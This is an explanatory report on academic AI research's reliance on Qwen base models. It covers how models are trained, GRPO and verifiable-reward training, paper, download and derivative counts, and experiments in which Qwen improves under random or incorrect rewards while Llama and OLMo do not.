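# Academic AI research's dependence on Qwen and other Chinese base models

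## What a base model is and why researchers chose Qwen

Qwen is a family of language models that the Chinese technology company Alibaba has published since 2023 for anyone to download. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and by repeating that step it can write answers, solve problems and produce code. Between 2024 and 2026 Qwen became one of the models academic researchers use most, especially for training models to reason through mathematics. Very few university groups train a language model from scratch. Most download one that a company has already trained and run their experiments on it, so they inherit whatever the company put into it, including the parts the company has never described.

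### How a language model is made

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for the Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The longest stage is pretraining. Developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, academic papers and code, and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token slightly better. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and question answering. A further 100 billion tokens prepared the model for long documents.

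At this point the developers have a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write a second question in the same style. Developers make it more useful through post-training. They first fine-tune it on example instructions with good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a score for each answer determines how its parameters change. The result is an instruct model, which has learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

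The line between base and instruct models is less sharp than the names suggest. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *OctoThinker* that mid-training has no agreed definition. They describe it as a stage that falls between pretraining and post-training in both computation and data, and that sharply changes the quality and mixture of the text. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and long worked solutions in their mid-training data, so a "base" model may already have been trained on a good deal of text that resembles exam questions with answers. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes something similar. Qwen2.5 was pretrained in stages on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation, including specialised mathematics and code data and synthetic text written by earlier Qwen instruct models.

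Cost explains why universities start from someone else's base model. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 high-end graphics processors to train their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from scratch. At two dollars per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding the research that produced the recipe. Pretraining their 7-billion-parameter model would take roughly 214,000 processor-hours at the speed they report, or about $430,000 if there were no crashes or failed attempts. By contrast, *Tulu 3* (2024), a post-training project that started from Meta's Llama models, reports 65 hours on eight processors for the final reinforcement-learning run of its 8-billion-parameter model. At the same price, that run costs about $1,000, which a doctoral student's budget can cover.

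### Open weights, full openness and two kinds of dependence

Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), run them and train them further. Fully open models, such as Olmo, Stanford's Marin and Apertus, also come with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can measure how an open-weight model behaves after an experiment, but they cannot search its training data to see whether the test questions were already in it. Ettinger and colleagues complain that all the leading open work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers builds on models whose pretraining and mid-training data nobody outside the company that trained them has seen. They are promoting a rival model, but their point is hard to dispute.

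For most of the period, choosing a fully open model over Qwen meant accepting much weaker performance in mathematics. On MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues measured 45.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, 19.1% for Olmo 2 at the same size, and 24.3% for the slightly larger Marin. Olmo 3 closed most of the gap with 40.0%, but it came out only in late 2025, when many groups had already built their experiments around Qwen.

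"Dependence on Qwen" can mean two things. A paper may use a Qwen model somewhere, perhaps beside several others, or its main result may come from Qwen models alone, in which case nobody yet knows whether the result holds elsewhere. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the first. Six of its ten base models were Qwen models, but the other four came from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, so readers can see what carries over. The team ran that comparison because earlier attempts at the same kind of training had centred on Qwen2.5, which they thought might not be representative of base models in general. Estimating how much of the literature might fail to transfer therefore requires counting the papers that use only Qwen, since a count of all papers that use it measures only its popularity.

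### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of this literature concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method named in *Tulu 3*. Before that paper, developers usually took the reward from a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a program that checks the answer and gives the model a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise.

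One problem in MATH is to find the remainder when the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 is divided by 8. The sum is 55, so the remainder is 7. The model writes out its reasoning and marks its final answer, typically in a box. A program extracts that answer and compares it with 7. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule-based grader of this sort, which uses algebra software to interpret mathematical expressions. The grader ignores the reasoning, so a muddled argument that happens to end in 7 gets the full reward, while a sound one with a slip in the last line gets zero.

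(The example also shows how close training questions can come to test questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, list this very problem among those they removed from their training data, because the MATH test set contains the same question with 9 in place of 8.)

To turn rewards into training, most of these papers use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question $q$ the current model writes a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The *advantage* of an answer is its reward relative to the rest of its group:

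$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers the remainder question four times and gets 7 once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer's advantage is about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely.

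How much more likely? GRPO tracks this with a ratio for each token $t$ of each answer, the probability that the updated model $\pi_\theta$ gives the token divided by the probability that the old model gave it:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

The ratio and the advantage together give each token a term of its own:

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

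GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of an answer, then over the $G$ answers in the group, and finally over the questions. Training tries to make the result, the full objective, as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathop{\mathrm{mean}}_{q}\ \mathop{\mathrm{mean}}_{i}\ \mathop{\mathrm{mean}}_{t}\ L_{i,t}$$

The clip keeps any single update small. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the old model gave a token in the correct answer a probability of 0.50. Raising that to 0.60 makes the ratio 1.2 and the token's term 2.08. Raising it to 0.70 makes the ratio 1.4, but the term stays at 2.08 because the objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, so there is no incentive to go further. For a wrong answer, the clip removes the incentive to push a token's ratio below 0.8. Clipping also turns out to matter in experiments that assign rewards at random. The last term, weighted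 by $\beta$, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Many later papers drop this term. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the term to encourage exploration.

GRPO suits small laboratories because it needs less memory than its predecessor, PPO. PPO needs an additional "value" network, usually about as large as the model in training, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to this efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1.

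The model learns nothing from a question when every answer in a group is wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when every answer is right. This affects the choice of base model, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will get all eight answers in a group wrong about 92% of the time, while one that solves it half the time will almost never get all eight wrong or all eight right. To avoid such groups when they trained Qwen2.5-Math, Yang and colleagues kept only questions that their models had answered correctly in two to five of eight attempts. Zeng and colleagues found that training straight from a base model fails when the problems are too hard for it.

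Researchers usually measure the outcome with MATH-500, a set of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues drew from the MATH test set in 2023. For a model that solves about half of them, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is around 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

### From Llama to Qwen

In 2024, researchers usually chose Llama, from the American company Meta, as their base model. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of which open models people download and adapt, Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and it peaked as a source of adapted models in the second half of that year. RLVR, now closely associated with Qwen, got its name in *Tulu 3*, a project from the same period that used Llama. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September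 2024. Lambert and Brand call this release the pivotal moment, though Llama stayed ahead in total downloads for another year.

The larger push for reasoning research came from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, which published DeepSeek-R1 and an experimental model, R1-Zero, in January 2025. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by GRPO directly on its base model, DeepSeek-V3, with rule-based rewards and no prior instruction tuning. R1-Zero still developed long, self-correcting reasoning, and many groups wanted to repeat the result. They could not easily do so on V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill about 1.3 terabytes of memory, compared with 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion. The groups needed a small base model, and according to Zeng and colleagues most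 of them chose Qwen2.5. DeepSeek also used Qwen. It released smaller "distilled" models, which it had trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, and built several of them on Qwen and others on Llama.

Llama 4 and Qwen3 both came out in April 2025. Nathan Lambert, first author of *The ATOM Report*, described 2025 as the year Llama ended and Qwen replaced it as the default. He wrote this in *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects around the start of 2026. Qwen3 only partly served people who work on base models, because Alibaba did not release a base version at 32 billion parameters, as Ettinger and colleagues note. Qwen3.5, the newest generation in Lambert and Brand's data, which run to March 2026, followed in February 2026. By then, Qwen already accounted for 69% of new adapted models.

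### Reasons for the choice

There is little direct testimony from academics about why they picked Qwen. Much of the published explanation comes from Lambert, who also works on Olmo and campaigns for stronger American open models. His counts of downloads and adaptations include those by companies and hobbyists, so his explanations may not apply to university labs. In *8 plots*, he attributes the adoption of Chinese open models mainly to their quality, since they had been the strongest on most benchmarks for over a year. He treats licences, sizes and documentation as secondary.

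Size is the best documented of the practical reasons for choosing Qwen. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each as a base and an instruct model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* presents the 3-, 14- and 32-billion versions as meant for users with limited resources, whom other open families served poorly. *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), by Hugging Face, whose website hosts most open models, credits Alibaba with building a family of many sizes where others built a flagship. Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's lead in downloads to its small models, though Lambert acknowledges that DeepSeek's models do better at the largest scale. At least one research team, Wang and colleagues, says it chose Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters because of their moderate size. A range of sizes also lets researchers test whether an effect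 grows with scale within one family, as Zeng and colleagues did with five Qwen2.5 models.

The argument that licences steered academics towards Qwen is weaker, and it rests on a doubtful inference. Alibaba released five of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use, including commercial use. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes Lambert's view that Llama and Gemma carry "very restrictive licenses" compared with Chinese models. But Lambert was writing about corporate IT departments, and in *The ATOM Report* he and Brand attribute Llama 3's earlier success partly to its permissive licence. Some Qwen models are also less freely available. The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions carry Alibaba's own licences, and Alibaba offered two larger Qwen2.5 models, Turbo and Plus,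 only as paid services. Wang and colleagues used the 3-billion version despite its licence.

Strong mathematics before any further training is a much better candidate. The measurements agree across three groups with different interests:

| Measured by | Test | Qwen base model | Qwen score (%) | Llama 3.1 8B score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (Alibaba) | MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.4 | 20.3 |
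| Zeng and colleagues (mainly university researchers) | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 13.6 |
| Ettinger and colleagues (developers of a rival model) | MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 19.2 |

Scores can't be compared across rows. The second and third rows are for the same Qwen model, but its scores differ by almost 19 points, presumably because the prompts and problem sets differ. Within each row, though, Qwen scores between two and five times as high as Llama. Zeng and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters, scored 15.8%, while the Llama model with 8 billion scored 13.6%. Qwen's advantage is limited to certain subjects. On a group of tests that Ettinger and colleagues use for factual recall, reading and commonsense completion, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.1 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.5.

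It is natural to infer that researchers chose Qwen mainly for this head start, though none quoted so far says so. GRPO learns only from questions that a model sometimes gets right, and a model that begins at 60% supplies many more of those than one that begins at 14%. Wang and colleagues add that R1-Zero's success had proved difficult to repeat on Llama. A student with a few weeks of computing time therefore has good reason to start with a model on which the method is known to work.

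Support in training software is the least documented reason. Wang and colleagues trained both Llama and Qwen in verl, an open-source program for reinforcement learning, with the same GRPO settings, so verl does work with Llama. Zeng and colleagues trained all ten of their models with one set of hyperparameters, although Llama 3.1 8B and three of the smaller models needed simpler prompts. The training materials that research groups share may favour Qwen. Wang and colleagues trained both families on problems that Zeng and colleagues had published, in a folder whose name contains "qwen" and the difficulty levels 3 to 5, the hardest of the three sets that Zeng and colleagues had prepared. If difficulty has to match the model, as Zeng and colleagues found, problems chosen to suit Qwen can put other models at a disadvantage in a comparison.

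## Counts of papers, downloads and derived models

Several groups have tried to measure how widely people use Qwen by counting papers, downloads or models derived from it. Their figures for 2026 range from about 1% to 69%, largely because they count different things.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (Dunivin, 2026) is the most thorough study of papers. It searched the full text of 21 million scientific papers from all fields and found 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors used a language model in their research.

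### How Dunivin separated use from mention

Dunivin filtered the papers in several steps because a search for a model's name, such as "Qwen", would also count the many papers that mention the model only to describe earlier work. Some model names also have ordinary meanings. In most papers, for example, "Solar" refers to solar energy and not the language model.

A program first searched for 159 name roots from 98 model families, allowing for version numbers, sizes and different spellings. It found at least one possible model name in 339,787 papers. The program kept doubtful matches because later steps could remove false ones but could not recover missed papers.

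For ambiguous names, a classifier then determined from the surrounding text whether the word referred to the language model, which left 220,844 papers. Another classifier identified papers whose own authors had used the model, whether by training, fine-tuning, prompting or evaluating it, or by generating data with it. "We evaluated the model on three benchmarks" counts as use, but "prior work evaluated the model" does not. The classifier saw a placeholder instead of the model's name, so it could not learn that papers usually use some families and only mention others. This step left 178,531 papers.

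The last filter removed statements in which authors disclose their own use of AI, for example to correct grammar. In a manual check of 150 such statements, only 9% described using AI in the research itself. The filter eliminated about 11,000 more papers. Almost three-quarters of the matches it removed were to ChatGPT, so without the filter GPT's share would look larger than it is.

For the question of use, a researcher labelled 150 passages by hand. Labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese language model, matched about 92% of the human labels, and the model then labelled 1,500 passages. Dunivin used those labels to train SciBERT, a much smaller model pretrained on scientific text, which processed the whole collection. On passages outside its training data, SciBERT matched DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time. Dunivin reports no direct comparison between SciBERT's labels and the human labels.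 If the two models' errors are unrelated, SciBERT's labels would match a human's on roughly 82% of passages.

These error rates apply to single passages, but the results are about whole papers, and a paper counts as using a family if even one passage passes. Suppose the classifier mistakes one mere mention in ten for use, and its mistakes are independent. A paper that discusses Qwen in five passages without running it would then count as a Qwen paper 41% of the time. Such mistakes inflate the figures for families that authors often discuss. They also remove papers from the single-family group, because a paper that used only GPT but wrongly gets a match for Llama appears to use two families. The single-family figures are therefore probably the cleaner of the two.

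### Qwen, GPT and Llama in published papers

For the first half of 2026, Dunivin counted 16,125 papers that used one model family and 29,000 that used two or more. The table shows the share of each group that used each family. The last column combines the two groups and is calculated from Dunivin's figures.

| Family | Single-family papers (%) | Multi-family papers (%) | All papers using language models (%) |
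|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2 | 64.6 | 57 |
| Qwen | 22.0 | 62.1 | 48 |
| Llama | 8.6 | 41.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 | 26.2 | 18 |
| Gemma | 1.9 | 14.6 | 10 |
| Mistral | 0.8 | 12.1 | 8 |

Scientists still use GPT more than any other model family, but its share has fallen a great deal from 80.9% of single-family papers in 2023. Llama peaked at 12.0% of single-family papers in 2025, and its share of multi-family papers, which compare several families, fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026. Over the same two years, Mistral, the main European family, fell from 20.6% to 12.1% of multi-family papers. Qwen now appears in almost as many multi-family papers as GPT.

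The number of papers that use only Qwen is a better measure of dependence than the number that use it at all. Of the 21,555 papers that used Qwen, 3,544, or about one in six, used no other model family. The rest used at least one other family, but not always to repeat the test on a second family. Dunivin's definition of use includes generating data and labelling examples, so a paper that trains only Qwen models on practice questions written by GPT counts as multi-family. The classifiers cannot distinguish it from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which trained models from four families.

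If the classifiers made no mistakes, between 8% and 48% of 2026 papers that used language models had a main result that rests on Qwen alone. The lower figure is the share that used no other model family, and the upper figure is the share that used Qwen at all. Narrowing the range would require recording which models each group trained and which it only prompted.

Qwen's share also depends on which papers are counted. Dunivin treats single-family papers as a rough proxy for applied research, in which a team picks one tool and uses it. Across the whole period, only 56% of these papers had computer science as their main topic, and 12% were in medicine. If a hospital team uses ChatGPT to summarise clinical notes, its paper lowers Qwen's share, even though the team would not have trained a base model anyway.

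Researchers who want to change a model need its weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed 137 papers that used closed models and found that researchers did almost nothing but prompt them. Of 258 cases in which researchers needed an open model's weights, 67% involved fine-tuning. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, but they reveal little about the process, which limits what scientists can conclude from the results.

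For research that trains models, the more relevant comparison excludes GPT and other closed families. Among the 7,097 single-family papers in 2026 that used an open-weight family, 49.9% used Qwen and 19.5% used Llama. The Qwen figure is an imperfect estimate of its share of work on base models, because Dunivin did not distinguish base models from instruct models, or training from prompting. For example, a study that sends questionnaires to a Qwen instruct model counts the same as one that trains the base model with GRPO.

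### Authors with and without a link to China

Data on where authors work place the strongest limit on any claim of general dependence. Dunivin examined 48,129 single-family papers for which the country of the first or last author's institution was known. In 28.9% of them, at least one of those two authors had a Chinese affiliation. In another 11.5%, neither had an observed Chinese affiliation, but a classifier judged at least one of their names to be Chinese. The remaining 59.6% had no observed link to China.

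Dunivin first found that papers with a Chinese affiliation had 2.87 times the odds of using an open-weight model family of any kind, after adjusting for publication date. Adjusting for research subfield reduced the ratio to 2.13, because Chinese researchers publish more in fields where open weights are popular. The ratio was 2.23 in the final model, which treats authors with Chinese names at institutions outside China as a separate group. If 30% of papers without a link to China used an open-weight family, a ratio of 2.23 would imply about 49% for comparable papers from Chinese institutions.

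The results differ when open-weight families are split by country of origin. The next table gives the adjusted probability that a single-family paper used a Chinese open-weight family, which is the probability Dunivin's statistical model predicts when every group has the same mix of subfields.

| First or last author | 2023 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese affiliation | 2.2 | 37.1 |
| Chinese name, no observed Chinese affiliation | 0.6 | 15.4 |
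| No observed link to China | 0.3 | 9.2 |

A paper from a Chinese institution was about four times as likely to rely on a Chinese family as a paper with no observed link. It was slightly less likely to rely on other open-weight families, 15.0% against 18.5%. Dunivin argues that researchers in China are therefore not choosing openness for its own sake, since they would then choose Llama and Mistral more often too. Price, performance in Chinese, and familiarity could all explain the pattern, and the data cannot separate them.

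Most scientists outside China who use a single model family do not use a Chinese open-weight one, although Stanford HAI's December 2025 policy brief, *Beyond DeepSeek*, describes these models as "unavoidable" in global competition. When these scientists choose an open-weight family, they are twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese one. The claim that academic research in general now runs on Qwen does not fit this group. But the use of Chinese models rose very quickly among authors with no apparent connection to China, from 0.3% to 9.2% in about three years.

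Open-weight models' share of the single-family papers with known countries rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Dunivin attributes 10.2 of those points to papers with a Chinese affiliation, which made up only a quarter of the 2026 sample. Papers with no link to China contributed 9.2 points.

The main weakness of the analysis is missing data. Dunivin could find an author's country for only about 1,400 (39.5%) of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026, so the comparison leaves out more than 2,000 of them. The bibliographic database Dunivin used may be slow to record affiliations for new papers. Adding authors' last known institutions did not help with the Qwen papers.

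The missing papers probably would not close the gap. In 2026, Dunivin found a country for 56% of open-weight papers with a Chinese-named author, compared with 72% of closed-model papers in the same group. For authors with other names, the figures were 67% and 81%. Open-weight papers are more likely to be missing in both groups, by similar amounts, so the percentages for 2026 are probably too low for authors both inside and outside China. But names are a crude stand-in for institutions, and the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

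Dunivin limited the geographical analysis to papers that use a single model family, so it doesn't show whether the same divide exists among multi-family papers, 62.1% of which use Qwen. The divide is probably smaller there, because researchers outside China who compare several open models have good reason to include the most popular one, whatever its country of origin.

### Counts from titles and abstracts

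Counting model names in titles and abstracts takes much less work than reading 21 million papers, and it makes Llama look more prominent. Miller and colleagues collected papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open model families and had at least two citations, then reviewed up to 100 of the most cited for each family. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both reached that limit. The search found only 35 papers to review for the first generation of Qwen and 11 for Qwen1.5, and some of those were irrelevant.

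The cap makes it impossible to turn these numbers into shares, since the true total for Llama could be 150 or 1,500. They also describe an earlier period, as the eight families did not include Qwen2.5 and the sample ends before the release of DeepSeek-R1. Even so, the study is evidence that Qwen was a minor presence in the well-cited literature until then. Chinese organisations were already taking part in work on open models, with 38% of sampled papers having an author at one, compared with 64% for American organisations. Some papers are counted in both groups. Miller and colleagues caution that their sample consists mostly of English-language research.

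AI papers from 2026 still name Llama more often than Qwen in their titles and abstracts. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model*, a page produced by an automated search service, covers 277,735 AI and machine-learning papers on the preprint site arXiv from December 2022 to 24 August 2026. In the last, incomplete quarter, 1.92% of papers named Llama in the title or abstract and 1.30% named Qwen. Llama's share peaked at 2.66% at the end of 2024.

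Keenable's *Qwen overtook Llama in the 2026 research sample* bases its ranking on a web search that found 67 mentions of open models in 2026 papers, 20 of Qwen and 12 of Llama. The gap is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8 points even if the sample were random, which it was not. The sample is too small to rank the two families. The page also deserves limited trust because it is machine-made and has no published method, and the same service has produced the opposite ranking.

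The larger count is harder to dismiss, and it does not necessarily contradict Dunivin. Researchers name a model in the title or abstract when it is the subject of the paper or part of the claim. When they only use the model to run experiments, they name it in the methods section. If most papers use Qwen this second way, as the default model for testing a new training method, a search of abstracts will miss nearly all of them. A paper whose title presents a general advance in reasoning may have tested it only on Qwen and not say so in the abstract.

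### Downloads and derivatives

Downloads are often quoted as evidence of Qwen's dominance, but they are hard to interpret. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and found that Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million, almost twice Llama's 476.0 million. In February 2026 alone, people and programs downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, more than double the combined total for eight other leading developers. Lambert and Brand warn that the release of Qwen3.5 that month may exaggerate the lead, although Qwen was also well ahead of the same eight in December.

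A "download" here is any request for a model's files from Hugging Face's servers. Software teams often run automatic tests whenever someone changes their code, and each test may fetch a small language model. A project that does this 50 times a day adds about 18,000 downloads a year without anyone otherwise using the model. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that such tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the totals, above all for small models, which are Qwen's speciality. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, had 108 million downloads by May 2026. Downloads can also understate use. A university that stores one copy of Llama on a shared disk and trains 200 models from it has downloaded it once.

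A change in method makes the growth curve even less certain. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the daily figures up to July 2025 but used unfiltered counts from August 2025 onwards. Qwen overtook Llama and built nearly all of its lead after the filtering stopped. The change applied to both families, so it cannot easily explain a twofold lead, but it could explain part of the acceleration if small models attract more spikes.

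In their lists of the most downloaded models, Qwen has four of the top ten models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the size that many university groups use. Alibaba had already tuned all four to follow instructions. The only two base models in that top ten are Llama 3 8B, with 42.3 million downloads, and Llama 2 7B, with 31.2 million. These are lifetime totals, which favour older models, but they still show that Qwen's downloads come mostly from models that people run as they are.

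Counts of derivatives come closer to measuring what researchers do, because someone has to train or adapt a model to make one. Lambert and Brand counted derivatives using the Hugging Face label that names a model's parent. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Chinese models together accounted for 70%. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

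Counts of derived models rely on labels that uploaders write themselves, and one person can upload dozens of small variations from a single project. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's first lead in derivatives to June 2024 but attribute that month's jump mostly to spam that got through their filter. They describe Qwen's share from May 2025 to March 2026 as 40% or more and growing slowly. The 69% for February 2026 therefore looks like a high point in the month of a major release, and 40% is a safer figure for the whole period.

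Qwen's lead also disappears in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models run by many companies and reports how much text each model processes. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the traffic among open models and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had 27.2%. Lambert and Brand say all their usage data show similar trends, which is true of the shift from American to Chinese models but not of Qwen. Businesses and developers who pay for a large model by the request use other companies' models, while Qwen is strongest among people who download small models and adapt them. In August 2026, Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* announced a free dashboard that tracks downloads and derivatives by country and organisation, so changes in both should be easy to check.

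### Why 48% and 69% can both be right

Qwen appeared in about 48% of the 2026 papers that used language models, and it was the parent of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. The 48% comes from adding Dunivin's two groups and dividing by all the papers:

$$\frac{3{,}544 + 18{,}011}{16{,}125 + 29{,}000} = \frac{21{,}555}{45{,}125} \approx 47.8\%$$

A paper that uses Qwen, Llama and GPT counts towards all three, so the percentages for papers add up to far more than 100. Lambert and Brand instead give shares of a fixed total, so when Qwen's share rises, the combined share of other models must fall. Closed GPT models appear in the paper counts but not in the counts of derived models, because nobody can download and adapt them.

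To make Dunivin's data more like the derivative data, count each use of an open-weight family once and ignore the closed families. The 29,000 multi-family papers contain 102,476 uses of a family, and 59.3% of them, or about 60,800, involve open-weight families. Adding the 7,097 single-family papers that chose an open-weight family gives about 67,900 uses. Qwen accounts for 21,555 of them:

$$\frac{21{,}555}{67{,}900} \approx 32\%$$

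The gap between Qwen's share of papers and its share of derived models has widened. In a paper that evaluates eight open models, Qwen counts for one-eighth of the uses, however important it was to the result. Papers that use only one model family avoid this problem, and Qwen accounts for 50% of the open-weight choices in them. These papers are the closest equivalent to derived models, which normally have one parent model.

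| Qwen's share | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | AI papers on arXiv that name it in the title or abstract, July to August 2026 |
| 22% | Single-family papers, January to June 2026 |
| 32% | All uses of open-weight families in papers, January to June 2026 |
| 48% | All papers that used language models, January to June 2026 |
| 50% | Single-family papers that used an open-weight family, January to June 2026 |
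| 69% | New derivatives on Hugging Face, February 2026 |

The remaining difference between 50% and 69% has several plausible causes. Companies and hobbyists upload derivatives but rarely publish papers. A single project can produce many derivatives but usually only one paper. Papers also appear months after the work they describe, so an article from early 2026 often reports experiments from the previous summer or autumn, when Qwen's share of new derivatives was lower. If that lag explains much of the gap, Qwen's share of papers should keep rising through 2026, even if nobody new starts using it.

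Papers that train models by reinforcement learning are a small part of these totals, and Dunivin does not count them separately. The share that relies on Qwen could be well above 50%, given how hard it was to repeat R1-Zero's success on Llama. A count would have to identify the models each group trained, ignore those it used only for comparison or to produce data, and note whether training a second model family gave the same result.

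## Reinforcement-learning experiments run on Qwen and on other families

Running the same training on Qwen and on another family is the most direct way to find out whether a result depends on Qwen. Shao, Li and colleagues did this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) with ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They replaced the usual reward with rewards that carry little or no information about the right answer, including a coin flip. On one Qwen model, training with the coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from training with a correct grader. On Llama and OLMo, it generally produced no gain and sometimes made performance worse.

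Some of the team, including Nathan Lambert, worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo. OLMo 2 still did poorly in their experiments, solving only 9.0% of MATH-500 before reinforcement learning.

### Useless rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics version of Qwen2.5. Shao and colleagues chose it because it performs well for its size before training and because earlier papers often used it. They measured a starting accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute.

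They trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on questions from DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and the team used these 1,024 answers for eight successive updates. A run took about a day on eight processors. The runs differed only in the rule that decides which answers get a reward of 1.

| Reward | An answer gets 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
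|---|---|---|
| True | it is correct | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| One example | it is correct, with a single question used for all training | +26.0 |
| Incorrect | it matches the model's most common answer, on questions where that answer is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | +13.8 |

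The model reached 78.5% with the true reward and 70.8% with a coin-flip reward. The choice of test problems gives a standard error of about two points, far too small to explain these gains, although the order of neighbouring rows means little.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the incorrect reward still favours mostly sound working, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones. A garbled response also gets no reward, because the grading program has to find an answer before it can check it.

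Neither explanation accounts for the coin-flip result. The model is right about half the time, so many of the rewarded answers are correct. But GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group, and on average half of the penalised answers are correct too. The effects of rewarding and penalising correct answers should therefore cancel.

Shao and colleagues gave random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and each setting eventually added 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a rewarded one, so roughly one question in each batch of 64 affects the model. A probability of zero produced no change, as the formula for the advantage predicts.

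Random rewards worked more slowly than the others. Halfway through training, the random-reward run had reached 65.0% and the true-reward run 78.2%. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is one reason to suspect that Qwen had already seen some of the older questions.

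### The same rewards on Llama, OLMo and other Qwen models

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models the same way. The two OLMo 2 models, one base and one instruction-tuned, stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and improved clearly only with the true one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved with the true and majority-vote rewards, the two that carry real information about the answer. On the AIME tests, it was the only model outside the Qwen family with notable gains from any reward. Each weak or spurious reward that helped Qwen failed to help at least one other model, and in some cases performance fell.

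Reinforcement learning with a correct grader also works on models outside the Qwen family, but Qwen models can improve with a less informative reward. A researcher who tests a simple substitute for a grader only on Qwen2.5-Math will probably see it succeed, regardless of what the substitute measures.

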